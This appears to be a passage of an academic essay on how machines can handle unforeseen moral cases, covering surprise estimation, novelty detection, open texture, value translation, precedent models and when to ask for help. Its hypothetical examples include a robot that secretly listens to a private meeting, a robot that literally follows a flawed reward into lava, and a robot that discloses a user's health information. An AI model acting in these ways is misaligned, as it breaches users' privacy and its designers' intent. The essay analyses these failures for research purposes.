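Economists have proposed a simpler approach, which Karni and Vierø attribute to Grant and Quiggin. It sorts actions by whether they could bring good surprises, bad surprises or no surprises, and ranks every action that could bring bad surprises below every action that could bring none. This requires no exact value, but it would block the first use of a risky new treatment, as the pessimistic learning agent would.

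Steele and Stefánsson would base the catch-all's value on experience. They discuss a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy-maker might favour the plan in every scenario she can describe and still reject it, because the unforeseen effects of major new technologies have tended to be harmful. Steele and Stefánsson point out that this caution is consistent with maximising expected utility, provided she gives the catch-all a low enough value. But if she gave it a higher value, going ahead could also maximise expected utility. The theory is compatible with either choice, so all the guidance has to come from the record of past surprises and how well it fits the new case.

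A discovery can also change how many more surprises one should expect. Karni and Vierø note that each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA raised new questions. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to allergy, 0.3 to infection and 0.1 to "something else", then learns that contamination is another possible cause and gives it 0.05. If the robot thinks the number of unknown causes is limited and contamination was one of them, it can take the 0.05 from "something else". If it thinks as many unknown causes remain as before, "something else" stays at 0.1, and allergy and infection fall to about 0.57 and 0.28.

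### Estimating the rate of surprise

Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of case will turn up. The problem first arose in sampling species, where a biologist might want to know the chance that the next butterfly she catches will belong to a species she hasn't seen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a hospital has recorded 200 cases, and 6 kinds of case appear only once, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%.

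We can see why this works by taking each of the 200 cases out of the records in turn and asking whether it would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 199. Only the 6 cases that were the sole examples of their kind would have been new.

The hospital could use the estimate to set the probability of the robot's catch-all. With the values used earlier for the medicine, the robot should withdraw it if the chance of a result as bad as contamination is above 2%. If 3% of cases are surprises, the robot should withdraw the medicine only if more than two-thirds of surprises are that bad, assuming the others make no difference to the choice. The staff still have to judge what share of surprises are that bad, but this is a more concrete question than what value to give an unknown outcome.

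The estimate assumes that the cases come from a stable source. If the hospital opens a children's ward, its records of adults no longer show how often the robot will meet something new. Steele and Stefánsson sensibly suggest expecting more surprises when an action is unprecedented or a situation is more complex than those in which surprises have occurred before, but this does not provide a numerical estimate.

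If the source is stable, 6 is still a small count, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 5%. Even at 3%, the robot has a 78% chance of meeting a new kind in the next 50 cases.

The estimate also depends on how the cases are sorted into kinds. If the robot files the patients with rashes under "allergy", contamination never appears in the records as a kind seen once, and the estimate is too low. If a specialist sorts infections by exact strain, many kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be high, although most of the new kinds will need the same treatment as the old ones.

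Past surprises can also help correct the probabilities of the familiar causes. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle they call Awareness Reflection. If you expect to become aware of more possibilities, and nothing else about you will change, your present confidence in a statement should equal the average confidence you expect to have in it afterwards. Otherwise, a bookmaker could offer you a series of bets that each seem fair to you but together guarantee a loss. Suppose engineers have extended the robot's list of causes ten times, and each extension lowered its confidence in its leading diagnosis by five percentage points on average. If the robot expects another similar extension, it should lower its confidence by five points now.

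### Detecting a new kind of case

Knowing how often unforeseen cases occur is not enough to identify them. An ordinary classifier can't identify them either, because it divides all its confidence among the labels it learned in training. It assigns one of those labels even to a kind of case that was not in its training data, and it may do so with high confidence if the case resembles one known kind much more than the others.

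In open-set recognition, a branch of machine learning, researchers build classifiers that can also reject a case as unlike anything they were trained on. One method is to reject a case if no label scores above a threshold. Another is to represent each case as a list of numbers, measure how far the new case lies from the stored ones, and reject it if the distance is too great. With both methods, the engineer has to balance the risk of missing novel cases against the risk of rejecting familiar ones.

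Because new kinds of case are rare, even a good detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose 30 of the next 1,000 patients are of a new kind, and the detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the familiar patients. It raises 24 correct alarms and about 49 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. It also misses six of the new cases. If the staff tire of the alarms and raise the threshold, the detector will miss more new cases.

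Statistical novelty also differs from moral novelty. A patient of 104 with a rare blood group and a tattooed face may differ greatly from every stored case, but the robot owes her the same care as anyone else. By contrast, suppose Ben is about to receive the last vial of penicillin while the woman in the next bed needs it. A detector that compares patients' records will classify his case as familiar, because his age, temperature and infection are all typical.

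A detector can miss a morally decisive difference because it measures distance using the features that the machine records, and usually treats a feature as important if it varies a lot or helps to predict the labels. A morally decisive feature may do neither. If a patient withdraws her consent to treatment, only one of several hundred entries in her record may change, so the detector will still place her very close to thousands of patients who consented. An engineer can give consent more weight, but only because people already know that it matters. If nobody has yet recognised that a feature matters, the engineer has no reason to give it more weight, and the machine may not record it at all.

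Monitoring the results of actions catches some cases that look ordinary beforehand. If three patients on the same medicine develop a rash when the robot's model predicted almost none, the prediction has failed, even though each patient looked typical. The hospital can then investigate before a fourth patient takes the medicine. But this works only if the machine observes the harm. At the waterworks, the program might flood tunnel A and find every water level as predicted while gas fills the school's basement, where the program has no sensor. Even if somebody installs a gas sensor, the program will still need a way to decide how much the gas matters.

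## How can moral concepts be applied to a kind of case nobody foresaw?

The waterworks program has no rule about gas, but a machine may already have a rule that might apply to a new kind of case. The difficulty is then in deciding what the rule's words cover. Suppose a family tells its home robot never to enter a private room. For years this means the bedrooms and the bathroom. Then the family starts meeting people online in virtual rooms, where everyone appears as an animated figure, and gives the robot an account. One evening Nora is in one of these rooms with a friend while her bath overflows. The robot could join the meeting to tell her, either as a visible figure or as an unseen listener. Would either count as entering a private room?

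### Clear cases and unsettled ones

*The Dynamics of Open Texture* (Kendrick, 2023) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. Hart says that the rule plainly forbids a car, then asks about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. The word "vehicle" has what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had, in 1945, named "open texture". Kendrick defines a word as having open texture if there is something for which neither the way people use the word nor any other fact settles whether the word applies.

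This differs from a missing fact, such as Ben's allergy. The robot could have a complete description of the virtual room and still be unable to determine whether it is "private" in the family's sense, because the family has never applied its rule to anything like it. A closed-world program with a list of private rooms would classify this one as not private. An open-world program would return "unknown", which is more accurate, but more facts about the room may never produce a yes or a no.

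A rule can also apply clearly and still give the wrong result, as when a fire traps Nora in the bathroom. Hart linked the two problems, arguing that the open texture of law leaves every legal rule open to unforeseen exceptions. *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) argues that he was mistaken. It is useful for a robot to treat the problems separately, because deciding what "private room" covers doesn't settle whether the rule still holds during a fire.

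### Translating old values into a new model

Theories of awareness growth deal mainly with what happens to probabilities when a new possibility comes to light. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens to values. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms at all, and it can't plan until it has reinterpreted the goal. De Blanc's method has four steps:

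1. Write the old and new models in the same form, as a finite list of states. For each action, give the probability of moving from any state to any other. For each state, give the probability of each sensor reading.
2. Consider translations that turn each new state into a mixture of old states, such as "93% private room, 7% common room", together with translations in the opposite direction.
3. Choose the pair of translations with which each model best reproduces the other's predictions about actions and sensor readings.
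4. Give each new state the average value of the old states in its mixture.

The last step works like expected utility, with the shares of the mixture as the probabilities.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends correctly and turned the new middle position into an even mixture of the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. But translating the new middle position into the old model and back recovered it only 28% of the time, because nothing in the old model corresponded to it.

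Suppose the home robot's old model has two states, a common room with a value of 0 and a private room with a value of −100. The command "go in" always takes the robot to the private room, and "back out" always takes it to the common room. Its only sensor detects whether people react to its arrival, which they do 90% of the time in the private room and 10% of the time in the common room. The new model has a virtual lobby and a virtual meeting, and the same two commands move the robot between them. People react 10% of the time in the lobby and 50% of the time in the meeting.

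The lobby translates exactly into the common room. The meeting is harder to translate, because the effect of "go in" matches the private room, while people's reactions fall halfway between those in the private room and the common room. The table compares three possible mixtures of the two rooms using de Blanc's measure of error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A perfect match scores 0. The rest of his total is the same for all three mixtures.

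| Share of "private room" in the mixture | Error about the command | Error about reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 93% | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The best share is about 93%, so the meeting gets a value of −93. If saving the bathroom floor is worth 85, the robot stays out.

Suppose the robot can join without appearing, so that people react only 10% of the time. The best share falls to 79% and the value rises to −79, so the robot goes in. It has become more willing to enter because nobody can tell it is there, whereas a privacy rule should make it less willing. The method preserves the old model's predictions, but those predictions don't include the family's reason for wanting the rule.

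To use the method, an engineer needs a value for every old state, a full description of the new model, and the same actions and sensors in the old and new models. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the sensors or actions change, and he describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. My example assumes a shared "go in" command, but driving through a door and logging into a server are hardly the same action.

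An engineer could avoid having to translate the robot's goal into a new model by defining it in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc objects that a reading is only a proxy for what people care about. For example, a robot with the goal of never startling anyone would always join unseen.

### Keeping several readings of the rule

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) observe in *Concept Extrapolation* that most human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably came with it. Surgeons can now stop a heart and restart it, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest them. The paper calls this breakdown "model splintering". Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new conditions while keeping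 as much of its meaning as possible.

Machine learning has the same problem. A classifier that learns from pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass may learn only to distinguish white from green. One system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images was really detecting chest drains, which are a treatment for the condition. In both cases, more than one rule fitted the training data, and the system learned a rule that its designers didn't want.

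Franklin and colleagues note that several reward functions can fit the same data, but they don't give a procedure for choosing between them. One possible procedure is to keep every interpretation that fits and look for evidence that distinguishes them. In the house, entering a bedroom meant bringing a body through a door, disturbing the people inside, and seeing and hearing them, so the family's rule could have been about any of these. In the virtual space, the robot can do some of these things without the others. It can appear with its camera and microphone off to show Nora a note, or it can listen unseen.

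| Reading of "never enter a private room" | Appear with a note | Listen unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Don't bring your body through the door | Allowed | Allowed |
| Don't disturb people who want to be alone | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Don't watch or listen to people who want to be alone | Allowed | Forbidden |

The robot can search its records for an earlier case in which some of the features were present without the others. Perhaps it once stood in the kitchen playing the sound from a monitor in the parents' bedroom, and the parents were angry when they found out. Their anger supports the third reading, because the robot hadn't gone through the door or disturbed them. Until it has such evidence, the robot can limit itself to actions that every reading allows, although the more readings it considers, the fewer such actions it has left.

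The robot can choose the right reading only if it is on the list, and that reading may combine several others. The monitor incident shows that the parents object to secret listening, but they may also object to interruptions. The evidence can also be biased. Franklin and colleagues consider it essential to retrain on new data during use, but a robot that learns from complaints will receive few about listening that nobody notices.

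Sometimes no evidence exists that would settle how a concept applies to a new case. People's earlier use of "death" didn't establish that doctors should adopt brain death as the definition once transplants became possible, so somebody had to decide. Similarly, evidence about the past can show what the family meant by its rule, but the family may have meant nothing in particular about virtual rooms.

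### Following earlier decisions

Courts often settle such questions one case at a time, with each decision limiting the later ones. The philosopher John Horty developed a formal account of this practice called the reason model. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) reports that Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit want to use the model in machine ethics, with a robot childminder as one possible application. People could then build up the robot's norms piece by piece instead of writing a complete set of rules in advance.

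*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes a precedent in the reason model as a situation, an outcome and the reason for that outcome. The situation is a set of factors, each favouring one side. A decision shows that its reason outweighs the losing side's factors, and later decisions must be consistent with that ranking.

| Case | Factors for staying out | Factors for going in | Decision |
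|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | Private talk, closed door | Urgent message | Stay out, because of the private talk |
| Study | Private talk | Invitation | Go in, because of the invitation |
| Virtual meeting | Private talk | Urgent message | To be decided |

The bedroom decision ranks a private conversation above an urgent message. Joining the virtual meeting because of an urgent message would reverse that ranking, so the robot must stay out, even though the meeting has no door.

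*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a related account, Horty's result model, which disregards the stated reason. Under this model, a precedent is binding only if the new case has every factor that supported the earlier outcome and no extra factors against it. The virtual meeting lacks the bedroom's closed door, so the robot may either join or stay out. Whether the bedroom decision governs the meeting depends on whether the family recorded its reason.

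Now suppose Nora has posted the link to her meeting on the family noticeboard. No precedent compares private talk with the combination of an urgent message and a posted link, so even the reason model allows either decision. The family has to choose, and its choice becomes a precedent.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that the range of undecided cases narrows as precedents accumulate. It applies Horty's account to whether a child's tricycle is a "vehicle". If the only factors are that the tricycle is slow and used for recreation, nobody can classify it as a vehicle, because neither factor is a reason to prohibit it. The narrowing is plausible while the set of factors stays the same. But ten factors can form 1,024 combinations, and each new factor doubles the number. A virtual space may introduce several new factors at once, such as invisibility, recording and posted links.

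The reason model needs a list of factors, knowledge of which side each one favours, and decisions from somebody with the authority to make them. A bad early decision can bind the robot for years. Precedents can also conflict, with one requiring the robot to go in and another requiring it to stay out. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* extends the reason model to sets of precedents that contain such conflicts, so that one inconsistency need not make the whole set useless.

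A further dispute concerns intermediate factors, such as "private talk", which one has to infer from simpler facts like lowered voices or a password. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a role for these factors in precedent against Trevor Bench-Capon, who thinks they have none. His main criticism is that hierarchical models of precedent ignore how strongly the simpler facts establish an intermediate factor. For example, whispering behind a locked door and chatting in a virtual room whose password half the school knows might both count simply as "private talk". *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) replies that one version of the models can handle his examples. But his worry is especially relevant to new kinds of case, where the signs of privacy may be unfamiliar and weak.

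### Ranking plans that nobody approved in advance

Louise Dennis and her colleagues use general principles as a backup for ordinary plans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their ETHAN system, whose normal behaviour they assume is ethical because developers have tested or verified it. In exceptional circumstances, a planner generates new plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. ETHAN then ranks the plans using an ethical policy, which lists principles in order of seriousness.

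Dennis and Fisher give the example of an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its principles, starting with the most serious, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage itself and not to damage property. It prefers plans that violate fewer and less serious principles. It therefore chooses an empty field if there is one. Otherwise, it prefers an empty public road, where it risks only property, to a field with people in it. The developers used a model checker to test every combination of plans and confirmed that the aircraft used the road only when no empty field was available.

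The home robot's approved plan for delivering a message is to knock on the door, which is impossible in a virtual room. Suppose its planner generates three alternatives, and the policy ranks the principles in the order shown, most serious first.

| Plan | Principle it violates |
|---|---|
| Listen unseen and wait for a pause | Don't observe people secretly |
| Do nothing | Don't let the home be damaged |
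| Appear in the meeting | Don't interrupt people |

The robot appears in the meeting and tells Nora about the bath. Because the policy leaves out the family's original rule, the robot didn't have to decide whether the meeting was a private room. If an engineer adds "never enter a private room" at the top of the policy, the planner must decide whether to label "appear in the meeting" as a violation, so the problem of open texture now arises in labelling the plan rather than in choosing it.

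ETHAN therefore needs a ranked list of principles, correct labels, and novelty detection to recognise exceptional circumstances. ETHAN can fail if the label misses a harm, as Briggs's robot M1 missed the falling tower. The planner may also overlook a better plan, such as sending a message to Nora's phone. Under a ranking of principles, all violations of the same principle count equally, so interrupting a chat is as bad as interrupting an online exam.

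### Does a feature always count the same way?

Both the precedent model and the ranking of plans assume that a moral feature always counts in the same direction. In the precedent model, for example, a factor that favours going in can never favour staying out. Moral particularists, of whom the philosopher Jonathan Dancy is the best known, reject this assumption. They argue that how a feature counts depends on the other features of the case, and that there is no limit to the features that could make a difference. If they are right, no finite set of principles can determine in advance how features will count in every new case.

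If nobody objects to the robot's presence in a bedroom, that is a reason to think it may stay. But if the robot is listening unseen, the lack of objections is no such reason, because nobody knows it is there. If Nora has turned off objections from her friend, the friend's silence may even be a reason for suspicion.

In *Moral Artifacts*, Jun Kyung You criticises most researchers in the field for holding what he calls the "Subsumptivist Generalist Position", roughly the view that we decide a case by applying a general principle to it. He suggests that particularism may be a better basis for artificial agents. A particularist machine would presumably learn to judge whole cases instead of applying principles. But it would still have to generalise from old cases to new ones, and its designers would find it harder to check in advance how it would behave.

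Generalists can reply that the principle about objections was badly stated. On their view, the morally relevant feature is that people know the robot is there and freely accept it, and this may count in favour of staying in every case. Particularists will look for a further exception, such as a person who accepts the robot only because she is mistaken about what it records. Generalists can add another condition, but it is hard to show that the list of conditions will ever be complete.

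Generalists can also use principles that allow exceptions. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) uses another theory of Horty's, in which default rules connect premises with conclusions and some rules have priority over others. For example, the default "if nobody knows you are there, leave" could have priority over the default "if nobody objects, you may stay". A few ranked defaults can handle many combinations of familiar features, but the ranking doesn't cover features that no rule mentions.

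Some evidence suggests that a machine could learn how much reasons weigh from fairly few examples. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024) reports that its method was at least 95% accurate under reasonable conditions, and at least 80% accurate when the training data covered only a small percentage of all possible cases. This supports generalism where the weights are stable. But listing all possible cases requires first fixing the features that make them up, so we can't infer from this result how well the method would handle invisibility when it first appears.

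For engineering purposes, the particularist objection seems right about simple features such as "nobody objects", but it doesn't make principles useless. A principle can work well for years in the setting people wrote it for. When the setting changes, it is a mistake to assume that each feature still counts as it did before.

### Revising the rules while the machine is running

If nobody can complete the rules in advance, people need to be able to change them during use. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes an agent that updates its norms from what a user tells it. In the paper's example, a user named Karli first tells the agent not to share her medical records, then says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The agent treats this permission as an exception to the general ban. If Karli then repeats the general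 ban, the agent drops the exception.

The designer also chooses a default for behaviour that the user hasn't mentioned. Olson and colleagues suggest prohibiting sensitive acts by default, such as sharing personal information, and permitting simple ones, such as walking. When the default is to prohibit, a narrow ban overrides a broad permission, regardless of which came first. For instance, if Karli allows the agent to share her records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the ban holds even if she gave the permission later.

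Olson and colleagues tested the method with a chatbot called SocialBot in 1,536 artificial dialogues about whether it could reveal a user's likes and dislikes. It answered correctly every time. This is good evidence that the program implements the rules, but the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and every dialogue concerned the same act of sharing preferences. The method also handles only one person's norms at a time.

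The most important limitation for the home robot is that its program needs background knowledge to work out which acts a norm covers. Suppose Nora has told the robot never to enter a private room but has allowed it to use her accounts. Joining her meeting uses her account, so the permission applies. The ban would override the permission only if the program could derive that joining a meeting is a way of entering a private room. It can't, so the robot joins, even though the program prohibits acts by default. Nora can then tell it "don't join my meetings", which will work from the next meeting.

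*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for people to add or remove a robot's rules while it is running. Each rule has a default response followed by "unless" clauses, and a later clause overrides an earlier one. The paper's example is a care robot in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages him instead. If it has already encouraged him, it asks how he is, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

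De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real robot, and found that enforcing the rules added a negligible delay. A rule can also be limited to a scope, such as mealtimes or training sessions. So once somebody realises that virtual meetings need their own rule, the family could add one without changing what the robot does in bedrooms.

Letting users revise the rules raises the question of which rules they may change. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "hard" ethics, the fixed limits from law and safety, from "soft" ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. In the paper's example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but how much it may disturb wildlife or intrude on people's privacy can vary with the season, the place and what the community wants.

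Autili and colleagues propose that designers specify how a system acquires and revises ethical preferences, instead of fixing all the preferences themselves. Their paper is a research agenda without a working solution. Its open problems include how to negotiate between people who disagree and how to learn from feedback without letting somebody manipulate the system. For example, Nora's brother might tell the robot that Nora is happy for it to listen to her meetings and report back to him.

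Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any preferences that seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. If one scenario involved spying on a family member, the check might catch the brother's instruction. But the check covers only the scenarios on its list, so somebody would have to add virtual meetings before it could cover them.

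## When should a machine ask, wait or decline instead of acting?

Nora's robot could have asked her before joining her first online meeting. Researchers use "deferral" to mean passing a decision to a person, or postponing it, instead of acting on present information. Deferral has drawbacks, because questions take people's time and some decisions can't wait. Decision theorists can calculate when a question is worth asking, provided the machine can represent its uncertainty.

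### What an answer is worth

Suppose Nora is out when her mother phones to ask how Nora's medical test went. The robot has seen that the result is good. Telling her mother is worth 10 if Nora doesn't mind and −50 if she wanted to keep the result to herself. The robot estimates an 80% chance that she doesn't mind.

| | Nora doesn't mind (0.8) | Nora minds (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
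| Tell her mother | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask Nora, then do as she wishes | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Without more information, the robot should say nothing. The value of information is the expected utility of the best choice with the information, minus that of the best choice without it. Here it is 8 − 0 = 8, so the robot should message Nora if the interruption and her mother's wait together reduce expected utility by less than 8.

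A less reliable answer is worth less. Suppose the robot can only reach Nora's brother, who judges her wishes correctly 90% of the time. He will rightly approve with probability 0.72 and wrongly approve with probability 0.02, so following his advice has an expected utility of 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 6.2. If he is right less than about 56% of the time, the robot should stay silent even if he approves.

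The calculation relies on the robot's own probabilities, so an overconfident robot asks too little. If it were 99.9% sure that Nora doesn't mind, her answer would be worth only 0.05. A closed-world robot with no stored objection from Nora concludes that she has none, so it assigns her answer a value of zero and never asks.

A robot can also ask a useful question but fail to ask a more important one. Suppose Nora replies that it may tell her mother. The robot is now certain that telling is worth 10, so it calculates that further questions have no value. It reads out the clinic's letter, including the clinic's name. The clinic treats only one disease, so the name reveals what Nora was tested for, and she had told her mother that the test was routine. The robot's model contains no state in which naming a clinic does harm, so the robot assigns zero value to the question that would have prevented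 the harm.

A catch-all entry would help a little. If the robot gave a 10% chance to some other problem scored at −40, telling would score 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Asking an open question such as "Is there anything I should leave out?" would raise the score to 9, a gain of 4, if it always exposed the problem. But the 10% and the −40 are guesses, and Nora might not think of the clinic's name either.

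### Treating a goal as evidence

A robot could better judge when to ask if it knew which situations its designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how it could use that knowledge. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behaviour, has no penalty for lava. If the robot follows the formula literally, it will drive through lava when that is the quickest way.

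Inverse reward design treats Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a formula if it produces good behaviour in the training environment:

```
P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the
                                 behaviour it produces in training)
```

The number β represents how good Rob assumes Alice is at writing formulas. Her training environment has plenty of grass, so her penalty for grass is strong evidence that she wants Rob to avoid it. The environment has no lava, so Rob would have behaved the same there whether her formula punished lava or rewarded it. The method therefore lets Rob recognise that he can't learn anything about lava from her formula.

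Rob still needs a way to act on his uncertainty. Suppose each dirt square subtracts 1 point. The short route crosses four dirt squares and one lava square, and the detour crosses nine dirt squares. As far as Rob can tell, Alice is equally likely to value crossing lava at +50 or −50.

| Route | Lava is worth +50 | Lava is worth −50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 46 | −54 | −4 |
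| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 |

If Rob maximizes his average score across the goals he considers plausible, he drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have him plan for the worst of those goals, a version of maximin, and he takes the detour. Asking Alice first would be better still, because if he knew her answer before choosing a route, his expected score would be 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × (−9) = 18.5.

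On simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, the method reliably kept the robot out of the lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 measurements of each square. It still avoided lava if the reward formula used these measurements directly. It did worse if a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to put lava into one of those categories.

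The harder test matters for unforeseen moral cases because it shows that a robot can be cautious about something it has no label for. But this works only if the robot's sensors register a difference, and the waterworks program had no sensor for gas. The goals the robot considers must also include one close to the true goal. Another drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that planning for the worst makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

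They expected the key to solving this to be asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the idea by asking the designer to compare possible reward functions, choosing the comparisons that should be most informative. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate formula for each of several environments, then combines the formulas as evidence of one underlying goal. Both should reduce Rob's uncertainty about anything that appears in at least one environment or comparison, but not about lava if nobody thinks to include it.

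### Asking before an irreversible mistake

A robot that keeps learning while it works faces a harder problem, because most learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour and rely on recovering from their mistakes. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in general, a learner that can consult a mentor either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

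However, a learner can learn safely in a world with catastrophes if its mentor follows a policy of a kind the learner could learn in a world without them. Over time, the rate at which the learner asks questions falls towards zero, as does the extra risk compared with leaving everything to the mentor.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this result to agents that also have to do their job well. At each step, their agent does the following:

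1. An ordinary learning program proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose that action.
3. If no such situation is similar enough, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. At random intervals it also asks the mentor, to keep learning.

The proof assumes that knowledge carries over between similar situations. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, the added risk of repeating it in another is at most proportional to the distance between the two. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer.

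The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of decisions, but often only just. If n numbers describe each situation, the agent asks about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions in T steps, on top of those it asks in unfamiliar situations. Over a million steps, that comes to:

| Numbers describing a situation | Random questions | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
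| 50 | 873,000 | 87% |

A hospital record has far more than 50 entries. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and they suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe must also measure the distance between situations perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has. The assumption is especially doubtful for moral decisions, because the agent, like the novelty detectors, could overlook a patient's withdrawn consent. They discuss a similar problem, in which the risk that a spot is cancerous jumps at exactly 3 mm, and reply that a better encoding would place spots on either side of that threshold far apart. That works only for differences that someone already knows are important.

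The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor wouldn't have noticed the clinic's name in Nora's letter, the agent can read it out and still count as having done well.

### Questions that could change a moral verdict

A machine that detects an unfamiliar situation still has to work out what to ask about it. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to find questions whose answers would alter a moral judgement. The system works with Delphi, an earlier model that rates short descriptions of actions as bad, OK or good. Delphi rates offering someone a cup of coffee favourably. "Who did you offer it to?" is a more useful question than "When did you offer it?", because the recipient might be a colleague or a toddler, while few answers about the time would change the judgement.

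For each question, a second model generates one answer that would support the original judgement and one that would weaken it. The system adds each answer to the description and has Delphi judge both versions. The question receives a larger reward the more Delphi's two sets of probabilities differ, and reinforcement learning makes high-reward questions more common.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the questions on 500 situations. Human raters tried to think of one answer that would support their judgement of the situation and another that would reverse it.

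| Method | Raters could think of both answers | Imagined answers that changed Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 0.44 | 25% |
| Asking a "why" question | 0.37 | 22% |
| Picking the question with the greatest effect on Delphi | 0.35 | 33% |
| The same question model without reinforcement learning | 0.34 | 21% |

ClarifyDelphi scored highest with the raters, though only modestly higher than simply asking "why". The third method changed Delphi's verdict most often but scored lower with the raters, which suggests that Delphi is oddly sensitive to some of the questions it found. Pyatkin and colleagues note that Delphi is inconsistent and that most of their crowdworkers lived in the United States, so the questions reflect what seems relevant there.

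The reward also differs from the value of information because it doesn't account for how likely each answer is or how much is at stake. "Was the coffee poisoned?" could score very well, though the answer is almost always no. However, an engineer doesn't have to list the possible states for the system. The model that generates the hypothetical answers can use anything it learned from text, which might include the fact that a clinic's name can reveal a diagnosis.

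### When the answer helps somebody else

Sometimes the machine has information that someone else needs. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents deontic action model logic for reasoning about such cases. In this logic, an agent ought to perform the act with the highest average value across the situations it considers possible after acting.

The logic gives the right answer to a well-known puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking either shaft therefore saves five on average, so the agent ought to block neither. But the logic counts every possibility equally. If the miners were 95% likely to be in shaft A, blocking it would save 9.5 on average, and the logic would still imply that the agent ought to block neither. Cignarale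 plans to add probabilities.

In a second example, Alice must choose a drug for a patient. One drug almost always works, but does nothing for people with a certain allergy. The other works for 40% of patients, with or without the allergy. Alice doesn't know that this patient is allergic, so she gives the first drug an average of 50 and ought to choose it. Her colleague Bethany does know. If Bethany tells her, the first drug's average falls to 0 and Alice ought to choose the second.

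Cignarale's introduction describes an act as most desirable when it greatly reduces uncertainty and has better consequences, but the formal rule includes only the consequences. Telling Alice and keeping quiet have the same average value for Bethany, 20, because she averages over both drugs that Alice might give. The rule makes telling obligatory only under the condition that Alice ends up knowing about the allergy, which keeping quiet can't achieve. It would be simpler to reach the same conclusion by letting Bethany predict that Alice will do what seems best to her. Telling would then score 40 and keeping quiet 0, with no need for a separate bonus for reducing uncertainty.

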